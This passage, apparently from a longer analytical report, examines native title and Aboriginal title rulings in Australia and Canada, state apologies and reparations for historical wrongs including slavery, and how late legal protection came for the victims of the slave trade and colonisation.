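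The Commonwealth accepted that native title was property but argued that the Crown had always had the power to end it, so ending it took nothing from anyone. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing no. 131* (2025) explains the court's answer, which was that parliament can abolish any property right by a valid law, yet people still fully own their houses. Treating native title as weaker would also have denied its holders equality before the law, which four of the judges called the motivating rationale of *Mabo*. The briefing's account is credible partly because the Solicitor's own lawyers had acted for the Commonwealth, which lost.

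*‘Just terms’, native title and the territories* (Fellows and Mills) concludes that the decision exposes the Commonwealth to significant liability for acts going back to the early 1900s. Two of the judges acknowledged that the consequences could be serious but thought they should still state the law correctly. The decision is much harder to dismiss as a token gesture than *Mabo* was.

The ruling still leaves the land with its current holders. The claimants argue that the old acts were invalid and that the Native Title Act later validated them in return for compensation. On that argument, taxpayers would pay and the mining leases would stand. The amounts may be modest. In 2019 the High Court awarded about A$2.5 million for a group's losses in the small town of Timber Creek, including A$1.3 million for cultural loss. It valued the group's non-exclusive rights at half the price of freehold.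 The constitution's just-terms guarantee binds only the Commonwealth, so it does not require payment from the colonial and state governments that carried out most of the dispossession.

### When a claim reached private land

In August 2025, Justice Barbara Young of the British Columbia Supreme Court found that the Cowichan people had title to part of the roughly 1,846 acres they claimed in Richmond, a city in greater Vancouver. The claim covered land around Tl'uqtinus, which JFK Law's *In landmark Cowichan Tribes decision BC Supreme Court addresses coexistence* describes as their traditional summer village. The area where Young found title included land that others held in fee simple, the ordinary form of private ownership, and she ruled that some of this land should return to the Cowichan. OKT Law's *The historic Cowichan decision* (2025) calls both rulings firsts for a Canadian court. The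 trial took 513 days and the judgment runs to 863 pages, according to Seaman's *The Cowichan decision confirms Aboriginal title in an urban area*.

In Australia, a freehold grant would have extinguished the Cowichan's title. Young held instead that the Crown had "unjustifiably" infringed that title by granting the land to others, as Powless (2026) reports in *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*. The Cowichan did not ask her to invalidate private owners' titles, and she did not. The land she ordered returned was publicly owned. But in *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada* she left later courts to decide how far Aboriginal title limits what private owners can do.

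The province announced an appeal within a week, according to *Cowichan Nation descendants successful in land claims in 'longest trial' in Canada* (Khan, 2025). Premier David Eby said the judge had made serious errors. Two neighbouring First Nations had also opposed the claim in court, so the dispute was not only between the strong and the weak. Montrose Properties, which owns about 120 hectares of industrial land in the title area, tried to reopen the trial. *First Nation chief says landowner waited too long* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Justice Young refused and called the attempt an abuse of process.

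Many residents feared for their homes. In December 2026, *Anxiety and confusion* (Daflos, 2026) described a "private property panic" after the ruling, under a headline saying that the case had not upended private property rights. Higher courts have yet to settle the question. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal in a New Brunswick case about title and private land, and as usual gave no reasons (St.Pierre, 2026, *Supreme Court silence leaves questions lingering over Aboriginal title and private property*). In October it agreed to hear a separate claim to part of Nootka Island, off Vancouver Island (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal*).

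### Voters and parliaments

In 2019, British Columbia passed the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act (DRIPA) with no votes against. The act committed the province to bring its laws into line with a United Nations declaration. The province seemed to have given up little until two First Nations used the act to challenge an online system for registering mineral claims. They won in the province's appeal court in 2025, and the government, led by the same party that had introduced DRIPA, appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada.

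That government lost the election of 24 October 2026 to the Conservatives, who had not governed the province for nearly a century (The Canadian Press, *Some of the election promises from B.C.'s incoming Conservative government*, 2026). The next day their leader, Lorne Doerkson, listed repealing the Act among his priorities (FVN, *BC’s New Premier Sets Out Aggressive Agenda Including Repeal of DRIPA*, 2026). The Union of B.C. Indian Chiefs has warned against repeal, and a chief called ripping up the Act a "declaration of war" (Global News, *B.C. First Nations chief warns ripping up DRIPA*). On 2 December the new attorney general asked the Supreme Court to delay the appeal until after the spring 2027 session, because repeal would leave little to decide (Joveski, *B.C. seeks pause in Supreme Court case*, 2026). Doerkson had also promised large tax cuts, so the result doesn't show how many people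 voted against Indigenous rights.

Australia's referendum of October 2023 is clearer evidence about voters, and it counts against the idea that the strong make concessions whenever they have little to lose. The government proposed an Indigenous "Voice", a body that would advise parliament and have no power to block anything. Most Australians would have given up almost nothing. About 60% voted no, and so did a majority in every state. Some Indigenous people opposed it because they wanted a treaty instead, but they were far too few to decide the result.

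Opponents of the Voice argued that it would give one group of citizens a special status. In New Zealand the small ACT party made a similar argument for its Treaty Principles Bill, which would have defined the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi in law and stressed that everyone has the same rights. These campaigners opposed recognition of a separate Indigenous status by appealing to equality before the law, the same principle that judges in *Mabo* and *Yunupingu* had used to protect Indigenous title. Hopster's warning that a demand for consistency can make people less inclusive applies here, because people who agree on equality can still disagree about whether it requires returning what an earlier generation took.

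In November 2024 more than 40,000 people joined a march to parliament against the Treaty Principles Bill, and in April 2025 members voted it down by 112 to 11. Māori could mobilise on a scale that the Meriam never could, as they had already shown in a dispute over the foreshore and seabed. In 2003 an appeal court ruled that Māori could seek title to these areas, and a year later parliament overrode the ruling by vesting the land in the Crown. A Māori minister left the government in protest and helped found a new party, which won seats, became a partner of the next government and secured the law's repeal in 2011. The replacement allowed limited customary rights but not ownership. As the power explanation would predict, once Māori had votes to trade, they regained part of the right that judges had granted on principle.

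The Cowichan have few votes, but they have some protection that Māori lacked in 2004. Aboriginal title has been part of Canada's constitution since 1982, and no provincial legislature can extinguish it, although British Columbia can repeal DRIPA with a simple majority. In November 1981 the prime minister and nine of the ten premiers had agreed on a constitutional text that left out Aboriginal rights, but they restored the clause after weeks of Indigenous protest.

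## What have apologies and reparations cost the states that gave them?

A court can order a government to give up land, but hardly anyone can force it to apologise, so an apology could be good evidence that the leaders of a powerful state have changed their minds about a past wrong. It could also be weak evidence, because a prime minister can read out a speech without giving anything up. The strength of the evidence depends largely on what the state paid along with its apology and what would have happened if it had refused.

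### How many apologies there have been

*Examining the 'age of apology'* (Zoodsma and Schaafsma, 2022) describes the Political Apology Database, the first large-scale count of apologies that countries have offered for human rights violations. It contains 329 apologies by 74 countries, mostly since the end of the Cold War, with the pace quickening in the last 20 years. Established democracies and countries becoming democratic were especially likely to apologise, and most of the apologies concerned wars or civil wars. On average, the apologies came more than a generation after the violations. In 1995, for example, Portugal's president apologised for the persecution of Jews during the Inquisition, centuries earlier.

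The number of apologies depends on what one counts as an apology. One version of a list of apologies has 376 entries, according to Blaeser's *Vizualizing Apologies for Human Rights Violations*. One entry is the 30-second silence that Queen Elizabeth II kept in 1997 at Amritsar, where troops under a British general had shot hundreds of unarmed Indians in 1919. Columbia University's *Political Apologies* list has looser criteria and 823 entries, including Mercedes-Benz's apology to China for quoting the Dalai Lama and a case in which an Albanian minority merely asked Greece for an apology.

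Japan has the most apologies in the database, with 60, but this doesn't show that it is the most contrite country, since a state whose first apology satisfied everyone would need only one. The database is better evidence of which wrongs governments are willing to discuss. Tilburg University's *Strong increase in the number of state apologies for human rights violations* (2021) reports that many of the apologies concern the Second World War and very few concern slavery. In her dissertation, *Make every word count* (2024), Zoodsma concludes that countries "cherry pick" the violations they apologise for. Apologies for the war may be more common partly because many of its victims were still alive to demand them.

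### Regret, apology and liability

To apologise, a government has to accept responsibility as well as express regret, according to the definition that Zandee and Regilme (2025), in *Why did the Netherlands apologize?*, take from earlier research. It can accept responsibility while denying legal liability, which is a duty to compensate that a court can enforce. In 2009, for example, the US Senate passed a resolution that apologised for slavery and segregation but added that nothing in it authorised or supported any claim against the United States.

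British leaders have often expressed regret without apologizing. Columbia University's list includes Theresa May's 2019 statement to the Commons that Britain deeply regretted the Amritsar massacre. In 2007 Tony Blair expressed only "remorse" over slavery, and his successors kept to that position for nearly two decades.

In 1999 Australia's prime minister, John Howard, had parliament express "deep and sincere regret" for past injustices to Indigenous people, but he refused to apologise because he thought living Australians were not to blame for them. On 13 February 2008 his successor, Kevin Rudd, apologised to the Stolen Generations for "the laws and policies of successive Parliaments and governments". Rudd said who was responsible, which Howard had avoided doing. But Rudd's government refused to set up a compensation fund.

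Canada's prime minister, Stephen Harper, apologised on 11 June 2008 for the residential schools, where church and state had separated about 150,000 Indigenous children from their families. He asked Indigenous peoples to forgive the government "for failing them so profoundly". The government had already agreed in 2006 to pay the survivors, thousands of whom had sued. The settlement resolved most of their claims, so by 2008 an apology carried much less legal risk.

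The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, apologised for slavery in December 2022. He spoke of "the past actions of the Dutch State" and addressed enslaved people everywhere and their descendants. In July 2023 King Willem-Alexander repeated the apology and asked forgiveness for his ancestors' failure to act against slavery. The government promised €200 million for education, commemoration and work on slavery's present effects, about €11 for each person in the country, but no payments to individuals. By comparison, researchers estimated in 2023 that the king's family had earned the equivalent of €545 million from the colonies between 1675 and 1770. In 2026 an investigation the king had ordered described how his family supported and profited from colonialism. Weber (2026), in *The Dutch royal family and the colonial past*, asks whether truth and acknowledgement are enough to bring the healing he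 hopes for.

The Netherlands apologised again in June 2026, this time concerning Moluccan soldiers who had fought for the Dutch against Indonesian independence. In 1951 the government shipped about 12,500 soldiers and family members to the Netherlands for what they understood would be a short stay. It dismissed the soldiers from the army and housed the families in camps, including a former Nazi transit camp. The Jakarta Post's editorial *A late apology, a longer reckoning* (2026) says that the Dutch know and teach their colonial history, but that its moral weight "remains strangely muted".

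### Why the Dutch apologised first

Public opinion alone does not explain why the Netherlands apologised for slavery when Britain had not. Zandee and Regilme report that 56% of people in Britain supported an apology in 2024, compared with 38% of people in the Netherlands in 2021. Caribbean governments were also putting more pressure on Britain than on the Netherlands.

Zandee and Regilme attribute the difference mainly to domestic politics. Small parties can easily win seats in the Netherlands, and two of them, DENK and BIJ1, campaigned in parliament for an apology. About 400,000 people with roots in Suriname, a former Dutch colony, live in the Netherlands, which gave the movement a large and fairly united group of voters. Black Caribbean people make up only about 1% of Britain's population, and their families come from more than ten countries. The British electoral system also makes it hard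 for a new party to take up their cause.

The power explanation fits much of this, since the descendants who won an apology were the ones with votes and seats. Dutch campaigners paid little attention to people the Dutch had enslaved in Indonesia and South Africa, whose descendants had no such voice. But argument also mattered. Rutte at first objected that slavery was too long ago. Sylvana Simons, the leader of BIJ1, reminded him that he had apologised for the Dutch state's conduct during the Holocaust, and told parliament about her own family's experience of slavery. Her argument was the demand for consistency that Singer thinks widens the moral circle, and it came from a member of the wronged group, as Anderson would expect. Rutte then apologised, though most voters had not wanted him to.

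States may also apologise partly out of concern for their image. *Apology Diplomacy* (2025) studies apologies as a way for states to repair their reputations abroad, and counts 137 apologies by states for violating the rights of foreign citizens. A government with that motive would have little reason to say more than foreign opinion required.

### What recipients think of apologies

"I needed him to tell the world" (Zoodsma, Schaafsma and colleagues, 2024) reports what victims' communities and the general public thought of apologies in El Salvador, South Korea and the United Kingdom. A related survey experiment, reported in Schaafsma's *Data for "Is Sorry Enough?"*, covered 11,111 people in 32 countries. Zoodsma's dissertation brings together the results, which show that in very different countries, both victims and other people cared a great deal about whether the state had openly acknowledged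 the wrong.

An apology may matter most where a state has denied what it did. When David Cameron apologised in 2010 for the British army's shooting of unarmed civilians in Londonderry in 1972, he also overturned an official report that had largely cleared the soldiers. The victims' families had contested that report for 38 years, and money alone would not have corrected it.

Many apologies are less clear than Cameron's. In *These Are Not Just Words*, Zoodsma, Schaafsma and colleagues analysed 203 apologies from 50 countries and found that most contained only some of the elements that victims are thought to need. According to Zoodsma's dissertation, governments use more evasive language when an apology is controversial, for example by regretting "what happened during this difficult period". Victims were also often disappointed by how little changed afterwards. Zandee and Regilme report that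 people in Suriname and the Dutch Caribbean responded to Rutte's apology with indifference and scepticism.

### Payments after a war

For most of history, countries paid reparations because they had lost a war. Hinrichsen's *When Nations Can't Default* studies the major cases since 1800 and argues that these reparations are unlike any other government debt, because a state that stops paying an occupying army risks its existence and not just its ability to borrow from bondholders. War reparations are therefore "paid under duress". The debtor paid in full in 12 of the 14 cases he tabulates. Germany was the debtor in the other two and negotiated its debts down.

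Two of his cases show that military power matters more than who won or who was in the wrong. Haiti won its war against France but later had to pay an indemnity because French warships were off its coast. The United States defeated Mexico in 1848 and then paid it, but also took about half of Mexico's territory.

Losing a war isn't enough to make a powerful country pay. In 1973 President Nixon privately told North Vietnam's government that the United States would contribute about $3.25 billion to reconstruction, but it never did. North Vietnam had outlasted the American army but could not threaten the United States itself.

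After the Second World War, governments began to treat reparations as a moral obligation and not just the victor's right (Lerner and Heinrichs, 2025, *The paradox of international reparations*). *You want slavery reparations?* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Lerner and Heinrichs count only 21 international reparation programmes since 1940. Former Axis powers paid for most of them, and none was for the slave trade.

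Lerner and Heinrichs argue that this list is short partly because negotiating reparations, which are meant to settle past wrongs, reopens painful memories and encourages further claims. A government that expects this may refuse to pay even if it is sorry. Iraq's payments for its invasion of Kuwait did end, however. A UN commission awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants, took the money from Iraq's oil revenue, and made the last payment in 2022, after which the Security Council declared the matter closed. No body has that authority over claims against Britain or the United States, both of which can veto the Council's resolutions.

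West Germany is the most important case because it kept paying after the pressure eased. In 1952 it agreed to pay Israel and Jewish organisations for Nazi crimes. EHNE's *From the Nineteenth Century to the Second World War* notes that the agreement helped West Germany regain its sovereignty three years later, and *German Reparations to the Jews after World War II* says it also gained economically. Only 11% of West Germans fully supported the agreement in a 1952 poll, and the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, needed opposition votes to get it through parliament.

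Up to this point, the power explanation works well. But by the time of Shelton's 2004 survey, *The World of Atonement Reparations for Historical Injustices*, Germany had paid victims of the Nazis about 103 billion marks, most of it after 1955. Some of the later money followed new pressure. For example, after former forced labourers sued German companies in American courts in the 1990s, the government and the companies set up a fund of 10 billion marks in 2000. But Germany also paid pensions to elderly survivors for decades, when stopping would have brought disgrace but not occupation. This is some of the best evidence that a state can come to accept an obligation it first took on under pressure.

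### Payments without a defeat

The United States paid Japanese Americans for interning them during the Second World War, although they could neither threaten it nor beat it in court. The government had interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens. A federal commission found in 1983 that racial prejudice, war hysteria and poor leadership had caused the internment. In the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, Congress apologised and granted $20,000 to each surviving internee. About 82,000 people were paid a total of $1.6 billion.

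Japanese Americans were about 0.3% of the population, and a lawsuit by former internees was failing. Their influence came from several members of Congress and from the memory of Japanese American soldiers who had fought for the United States while their families were in the camps. This helped them persuade other politicians but gave them no way to punish a refusal. Of the payments discussed here, this one best supports the convergence argument, although it cost Americans very little. The Act gave nothing to the heirs of internees who had already died. It also excluded most of the roughly 2,200 people whom the United States had brought from Latin America and interned, because they had not been citizens or legal residents. They received an apology and $5,000 each in 1998, after suing.

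Britain paid Kenyans when it was losing in court. Survivors of torture in the Mau Mau camps sued in London in 2009. *Time for Reparations* recounts that the government answered that responsibility for colonial atrocities had passed to independent Kenya in 1963. The High Court rejected that argument in 2011, and in 2012 it ruled that the case could go to trial despite the delay. In June 2013 the foreign secretary, William Hague, expressed sincere regret but continued to deny that Britain was liable. He announced a settlement of £19.9 million for 5,228 people, which left roughly £2,600 each after legal costs.

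After the settlement, about 40,000 other Kenyans sued. In 2018 a judge ruled against them, partly because too much time had passed, and Britain paid them nothing. The power explanation fits this outcome much better, since a government that had settled mainly out of conscience might have offered other victims something whether or not they could win.

The Netherlands compensated victims of a colonial atrocity two years before the Kenyan settlement, although *Time for Reparations* calls that settlement the first time a colonial power did so. Dutch troops had killed hundreds of men in the Indonesian village of Rawagede in 1947. The Dutch government expressed regret in 2008 but paid compensation only after a court in The Hague held the state liable to the widows in September 2011. It paid the claimants €20,000 each that December, and the Dutch ambassador to Indonesia apologised the same month,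 according to Columbia University's list.

Germany faced less legal pressure when it made its offer to Namibia. Herero and Nama representatives had sued Germany in New York in 2017 over the killings of 1904–08, but a judge dismissed the case in 2019 because foreign states are largely immune from such claims. In 2021 Germany nevertheless offered €1.1 billion over 30 years, mostly for development projects. Its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said Germany would now call the killings what they were "from today's perspective: a genocide", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Germany’s apology to a former colony*. The words "from today's perspective" leave Germany room to argue that genocide was not yet a crime in international law when the killings took place. The government also avoided the word "reparations".

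No one could have made Germany pay for its crimes in Namibia, but it did face embarrassment over them. After the German parliament recognised the Armenian genocide in 2016, Turkey's president pointed out that Germany had not dealt with those crimes. Many Herero and Nama leaders rejected Germany's offer because the German and Namibian governments had negotiated it without them, and by 2025 the governments still had not signed the agreement.

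The table compares these payments with one year of the paying country's economic output. The figures for wars are Hinrichsen's. The others are the total payment divided by output at about the time of the decision.

| Payment | Total | Share of a year's output | Pressure to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| France to Germany, 1871–73 | 5 billion francs | 25% | German troops stayed until France had paid |
| Iraq for the invasion of Kuwait, 1994–2022 | $52.4 billion | Over 400% | The UN controlled part of Iraq's oil revenue |
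| United States to interned Japanese Americans, 1988 | $1.6 billion | 0.03% | Campaigning and sympathetic members of Congress |
| Canada to residential school survivors, 2006 | Nearly C$5 billion | 0.3% | Thousands of lawsuits |
| Britain to Kenyan detainees, 2013 | £19.9 million | 0.001% | A lawsuit it was losing |
| Germany's offer to Namibia, 2021 | €1.1 billion | 0.03% | Embarrassment, and a lawsuit it had won |
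| Dutch fund after the slavery apology, 2022 | €200 million | 0.02% | Parties in parliament and descendants' groups |

States that had not lost a war paid amounts their taxpayers would hardly notice. Among these states, Canada paid the most and faced the most lawsuits. Most of the payments went to living victims, and fewer of them remain each year a government waits. *What Every Law Student Needs to Know* (Westley 2021) lists smaller American schemes that fit this pattern, including payments to people tortured by Chicago police and people forcibly sterilised by North Carolina. Governments seem most willing to pay when there are few claimants, which makes the descendants of enslaved people the hardest case.

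### The Benin Bronzes

Museums can return objects to descendants without estimating what a wrong was worth. In 1897 British troops captured Benin City, in what is now Nigeria, and looted several thousand sculptures and plaques, known as the Benin Bronzes. Many ended up in German museums. In 2022 Germany agreed to transfer ownership of more than 1,000 to Nigeria and handed over the first 20, while many others stayed in Germany on loan. The Netherlands returned 119 in 2025.

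Nigeria could not force either country to return the pieces, and the museums valued what they gave up, so these returns are fairly good evidence of moral conviction. But the loss fell on a few institutions, and the loans let German visitors go on seeing many of the pieces. The British Museum, which has one of the largest collections of Benin Bronzes, has returned none since Germany's agreement. An act of 1963 prevents its trustees from giving away most of the museum's collection, though Parliament could change that law.

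### The claim for slavery

On 31 August 2026 the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination set out a legal case for slavery reparations. News reports disagreed about whether countries are legally obliged to provide reparations (allAfrica, *UN Committee Presents Legal Case for Broad Slavery Reparations*, 2026) or to consider them (Ziegler, *UN Committee holds states have legal duty to consider transatlantic slave trade*, 2026). The committee wrote that states "must implement comprehensive reparatory measures for people of African descent", but its recommendations do not bind governments.

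The committee was answering Britain, which had argued to the UN in March that it had no duty to repair acts that were lawful at the time. *UN Calls Slavery Reparations a Legal Duty* (2026) explains that the committee based the duty on a 1965 convention against racial discrimination and on inequalities that exist today. The committee therefore did not have to prove that slavery was illegal in 1750. However, the convention promises remedies to people within a state's jurisdiction, so the argument is stronger for Black people in Britain than for people in Jamaica.

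Two months later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wrote that he was open to a formal apology for the slave trade. He rejected reparations because he did not think people today could be liable for wrongs "in which they played no personal part", as Newsday's *The UK's stance on its role in the slave trade is shifting* (2026) reports. Instead, he proposed working with other rich countries and investors so that poorer Commonwealth countries could repay their debts more slowly and at lower interest. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, opposed even an apology, which she called "a lever to wedge open the door to ask for cash".

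CARICOM, the organisation of Caribbean states, replied the next day. Its chair, Philip J. Pierre of Saint Lucia, acknowledged that no British prime minister had gone so far before, but said that an apology without repair would be incomplete. He argued that reparations concern the responsibility of states and institutions, which "does not expire with the passing of generations", and not individual guilt (The Voice St. Lucia, *An apology is necessary, but it is not sufficient*, 2026). He wants the talks to cover all of CARICOM's Ten-Point Plan, which includes public health, education, debt cancellation and monetary compensation (Ignite News, *CARICOM rejects UK position on reparations*, 2026).

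Pierre has the stronger argument, because states routinely ask people to pay for decisions made before they were born. Croucher notes that Britain was still repaying the money it borrowed to compensate slave owners until 2015. Burnham could answer that the lenders had a contract and the enslaved did not, but that is only because Parliament recognised the owners' claims and ignored those of the people they owned.

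Leaders at the Commonwealth summit in Antigua, which ended on 4 November, welcomed a "structured", time-limited dialogue, according to Noovo Info's *Les dirigeants du Commonwealth «saluent» la volonté de Londres d’ouvrir un dialogue* (2026). Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said the dialogue could lead to an apology at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but called financial compensation unfeasible. ABC News' *King Charles speaks to world leaders in Antigua* (2026) reports that King Charles III expressed sorrow and called the slave trade a "shameful chapter" of history, but did not apologise.

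The domestic obstacles to a British apology that Zandee and Regilme described had changed little by late 2026, but Caribbean governments had kept raising the issue at Commonwealth meetings. If Britain does apologise, Zandee and Regilme may have underestimated foreign pressure.

Jamaica has also obtained a referral to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, which is still Jamaica's highest court, on questions including whether Britain owes Jamaicans a remedy for slavery. A preliminary hearing is due in March 2027. Croucher points out that the judges could give only an advisory opinion, so they could not order the Treasury to pay.

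The sums in dispute are far larger than any a state has paid voluntarily. In 2023 the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, estimated some of the harms of transatlantic slavery at $100 trillion to $131 trillion. It put Britain's share for 14 countries at more than $23 trillion, which is over five times Britain's annual output and a heavier burden than Hinrichsen records for Haiti or Iraq.

Any figure for harms this old depends heavily on the interest rate. Over 200 years, each pound owed grows to

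- £1 × 1.02²⁰⁰ ≈ £52 at 2%
- £1 × 1.03²⁰⁰ ≈ £369 at 3%

so one extra percentage point makes the debt seven times larger. Critics can fairly say that no government could pay the Brattle figure. This doesn't justify paying nothing, though, and much of the Ten-Point Plan would cost far less. Burnham's proposal overlaps with one of its points, but he is offering easier terms on debts that CARICOM wants Britain to help cancel.

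### Is an apology cheap talk?

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs the sender nothing. An insincere person can send such a message as easily as a sincere one. Suppose an apology would earn a government goodwill worth 10, and the victims have claims worth 1,000. If apologising raises the chance of having to pay by five percentage points, the expected cost is 50, and an insincere government won't apologise. If lawyers can word the apology so that the chance rises by only half a percentage point, the expected cost falls to 5, and even an insincere government will apologise.

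By this standard, the US Senate's apology for slavery is weak evidence of what senators were willing to give up, because it came with a disclaimer. Harper's apology is also weak evidence because Canada had already settled most of the claims, though he may well have meant it. The American apology of 1988 is more credible because Congress authorized the payments in the same law.

An apology could also be a first step towards payment. In 2004 a German minister asked Namibians for forgiveness, and Germany offered money 17 years later. In Australia, Rudd apologised in 2008 but refused compensation. In 2021 the federal government announced payments of up to A$75,000, plus A$7,000 for healing, for people taken as children in the territories it had run. Badenoch's fear that an apology leads to demands for money therefore has some support, and apologies may cost more than they seem to at the time.

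But both countries had been sued in the meantime. Survivors in Australia's Northern Territory filed a class action a few months before the government announced its scheme, and the Herero and Nama had sued Germany in New York. In Canada and at Rawagede, legal action came before both the apology and the money. This order of events fits a real change of attitude that made officials and voters more willing to pay, but it also fits governments paying to end the nuisance of being sued.

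Canada later paid far more than it had for the residential schools. In 2016 the country's own human rights tribunal, enforcing a law that parliament had passed, found that the federal government had discriminated against First Nations children by underfunding welfare services on reserves. The tribunal ordered compensation in 2019. The government challenged the order in court and lost, and in 2023 a judge approved a settlement of C$23 billion. Even after Harper apologized for taking children from their families, the government had continued to underfund services that might have kept other families together.

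Burnham has ruled out payment before apologising, which makes an apology less costly and so weaker evidence of care. He would take a greater risk by leaving the question of money open until the talks with CARICOM finished. But Rudd also refused compensation, and a later government reversed that decision.

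## How late did protection come, and what could not be repaired?

About a third of the Japanese Americans whom the United States interned during the Second World War died before Congress agreed in 1988 to pay the survivors. Those who had died received no payment, whether Congress acted from conscience or political calculation.

### How long six groups waited

The table gives each lag in parentheses, in years from when the harm began. The apologies and payments are those of the national government responsible.

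| Case | Harm began | Harm ended | First effective legal protection | First apology | First payment to victims or descendants | Direct victims alive for either? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery in Britain's Caribbean colonies | 1630s | 1838 | 1834 (about 200) | None by November 2026 (about 390) | None (about 390) | No |
| Dispossession in what is now the United States | 1607 | 20th century | 1934 (327) | 2009 (402) | 1946, through a claims commission (339) | Only of the latest losses |
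| Killing of the Herero and Nama | 1904 | 1908 | 1908 (4) | 2004 (100) | Offered in 2021 (117) | No |
| Australia's removed children | About 1910 | About 1970 | 1969 (59) | 2008 (98) | 2021 (111) | Some |
| Kenya's detainees | 1952 | 1960 | 1960 (8) | None, but regret in 2013 (61) | 2013 (61) | Some |
| Interned Japanese Americans | 1942 | 1946 | 1944 (2) | 1988 (46) | 1948, for lost property only (6) | About two-thirds in 1988 |

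Some of these dates are judgement calls, especially the American ones. Britain tried in 1763 to keep settlers east of the Appalachians, and Congress restricted purchases of tribal land in 1790, but neither measure did much to slow the loss of land. The table uses 1934, when Congress stopped breaking up reservations into private plots. That protection weakened in the 1950s, when Congress withdrew recognition from more than 100 tribes.

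A 200-year wait for emancipation meant that generation after generation lived and died in slavery. A woman born into it in Barbados in 1700 had no prospect of seeing it end.

Even a short delay in protection can allow great harm when people are being killed quickly. Germany closed its camps in South West Africa in 1908, only four years after the killing began. By then, on common estimates, about 80% of the Herero and half of the Nama were dead. The government in Berlin had withdrawn its general's extermination order after about two months, but the army then put the survivors in camps, where thousands more died.

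The wait for payment seems to be getting shorter, but partly because unfinished cases are left out. Australia's removed children waited 111 years from the start of the policy, Kenya's detainees waited 61, and Japanese Americans waited 46 for payment for anything beyond their property. Some of the improvement is probably real, because recent victims have been able to find lawyers and use official records while they were still alive. But a wrong that began in 1952 can't yet have produced a lag of a hundred years, and a wrong that no government has answered has no end date. The Chagossians, for example, have been waiting to go home for more than 50 years.

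### How many captives had already crossed

For the slave trade, the share of victims already taken when protection came is a better measure of lateness than years. SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, an online database, estimates that about 12.5 million captives left Africa for the Americas between 1501 and 1866. The estimate is well grounded, since researchers have records of some 36,000 voyages and SlaveVoyages infers about 5,000 more.

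| By the end of | Captives embarked so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 2.2 million | 17% |
| 1750 | 4.7 million | 38% |
| 1775 | 6.6 million | 53% |
| 1800 | 8.6 million | 69% |
| 1825 | 10.5 million | 84% |
| 1850 | 12.3 million | 98% |

Half of all the captives had embarked by about 1771, the year before the Somerset judgment. Embarkations peaked at just over two million in the quarter-century from 1776 to 1800, when campaigners founded the London society.

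Britain and the United States both banned their slave trades in 1807. The database gives totals for 25-year periods, so finding the share before the bans requires an assumption. If captives left at an even rate between 1801 and 1825, then 7/25 of that period's 1.88 million had gone by the end of 1807:

- embarked by the end of 1807: 8.65 million + 0.53 million ≈ 9.2 million, or 73%
- embarked afterwards: about 3.3 million, or 27%

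A different method gives nearly the same figure. Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues (2014) report in *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* that ships landed 2.8 million people after the bans. About one captive in eight died on the crossing, so roughly 3.2 million must have embarked.

The British ban looks even later if one counts only the people British ships carried, since more than 91% of them had embarked by the end of 1800. Parliament also allowed a grace period. According to the New York Public Library, ships that had left British ports by 1 May 1807 could legally land captives until the following March.

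The Atlantic slave trade did not shrink much after Britain left it. About 80,000 people a year left Africa in slave ships between 1776 and 1800, and about 71,000 a year between 1826 and 1850. Between those two periods, the number of captives on Portuguese and Brazilian ships nearly doubled, and the number on Spanish ships rose from about 6,000 to 400,000. Much of this trade was still legal, because Portugal permitted it south of the equator until 1830. The historian John Harris estimates that illegal ships carried 1.65 million captives, about half of all those shipped after the bans. Slave traders also took more people across the Sahara in the 19th century than in any earlier century, about 1.2 million by the estimates in Boston University's *Global African Diaspora of Slave Origin* (2023).

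The case for abolition is stronger when we consider how many more people would have been taken without it. Eltis (2007), in *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, stresses that governments suppressed the trade while slaves were selling for higher prices than ever before. He thinks that if they hadn't, most of the millions who crossed the Atlantic between 1820 and 1920 might have been enslaved Africans rather than free Europeans.

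A more cautious projection also assumes that captives would have kept leaving Africa until 1900, but at the average rate of 1826–50. Another 3.5 million would then have been taken after 1850, when the actual number was about 226,000. On that assumption, suppression spared well over three million people, as well as the children who would have been born into slavery. Domingues da Silva and colleagues also estimate that seven to eight million people passed out of slavery in the Atlantic world between 1800 and 1888. Abolition came too late for most of the captives, but it was one of the most valuable things any government did in the 19th century.

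### The loss of the Americas' first peoples

The peoples already living in the Americas suffered a faster collapse. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combines 119 published regional estimates and concludes that about 60.5 million people lived there in 1492. The middle half of its results runs from 44.8 million to 78.2 million. By 1600 about six million people remained, a fall of 90%. In a summary for PRI (2019), Koch and colleagues put the death toll at 56 million, about a tenth of the world's population at the time.

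The figure for 1492 rests on more evidence than the figure for 1600. Koch and colleagues found only seven regional estimates of populations or death rates after the epidemics, so they took the median of several estimates for the whole hemisphere. Earlier scholars' estimates of the loss range from 40% to over 95%. Subtracting six million from 60.5 million gives the number of people missing from the later population, including those whose parents died before having them. This isn't strictly a death toll, because nearly everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway.

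Pattison (2025) reports a study of radiocarbon dates which found that North America's population peaked around 1150 and fell by at least 30% before 1500. This affects the baseline for measuring the collapse after Columbus in one part of the hemisphere. It doesn't make that collapse any less serious, and Pattison's account includes a warning against using the finding to justify colonial wrongs.

Most historians agree that disease killed more people than soldiers did. Smallpox, measles, influenza and other infections arrived one after another among people who had never met them. Koch and colleagues list at least eight, and a 30% death rate was not unusual for a new disease. If each killed 30% of those still alive, the share surviving all eight would be

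0.7⁸ ≈ 6%.

This explains how the Americas could lose far more of their people than Europe lost to the Black Death, which was a single disease. But the calculation treats the death rate as if it depended on the germs alone, when it also depended on what the colonisers did. Forced labour and relocation left people hungry and crowded. When most adults in a village were sick or enslaved, nobody could bring in the harvest or nurse the others. Koch and colleagues find no evidence that genetic differences made the epidemics worse, and they think war, slavery and famine probably did.

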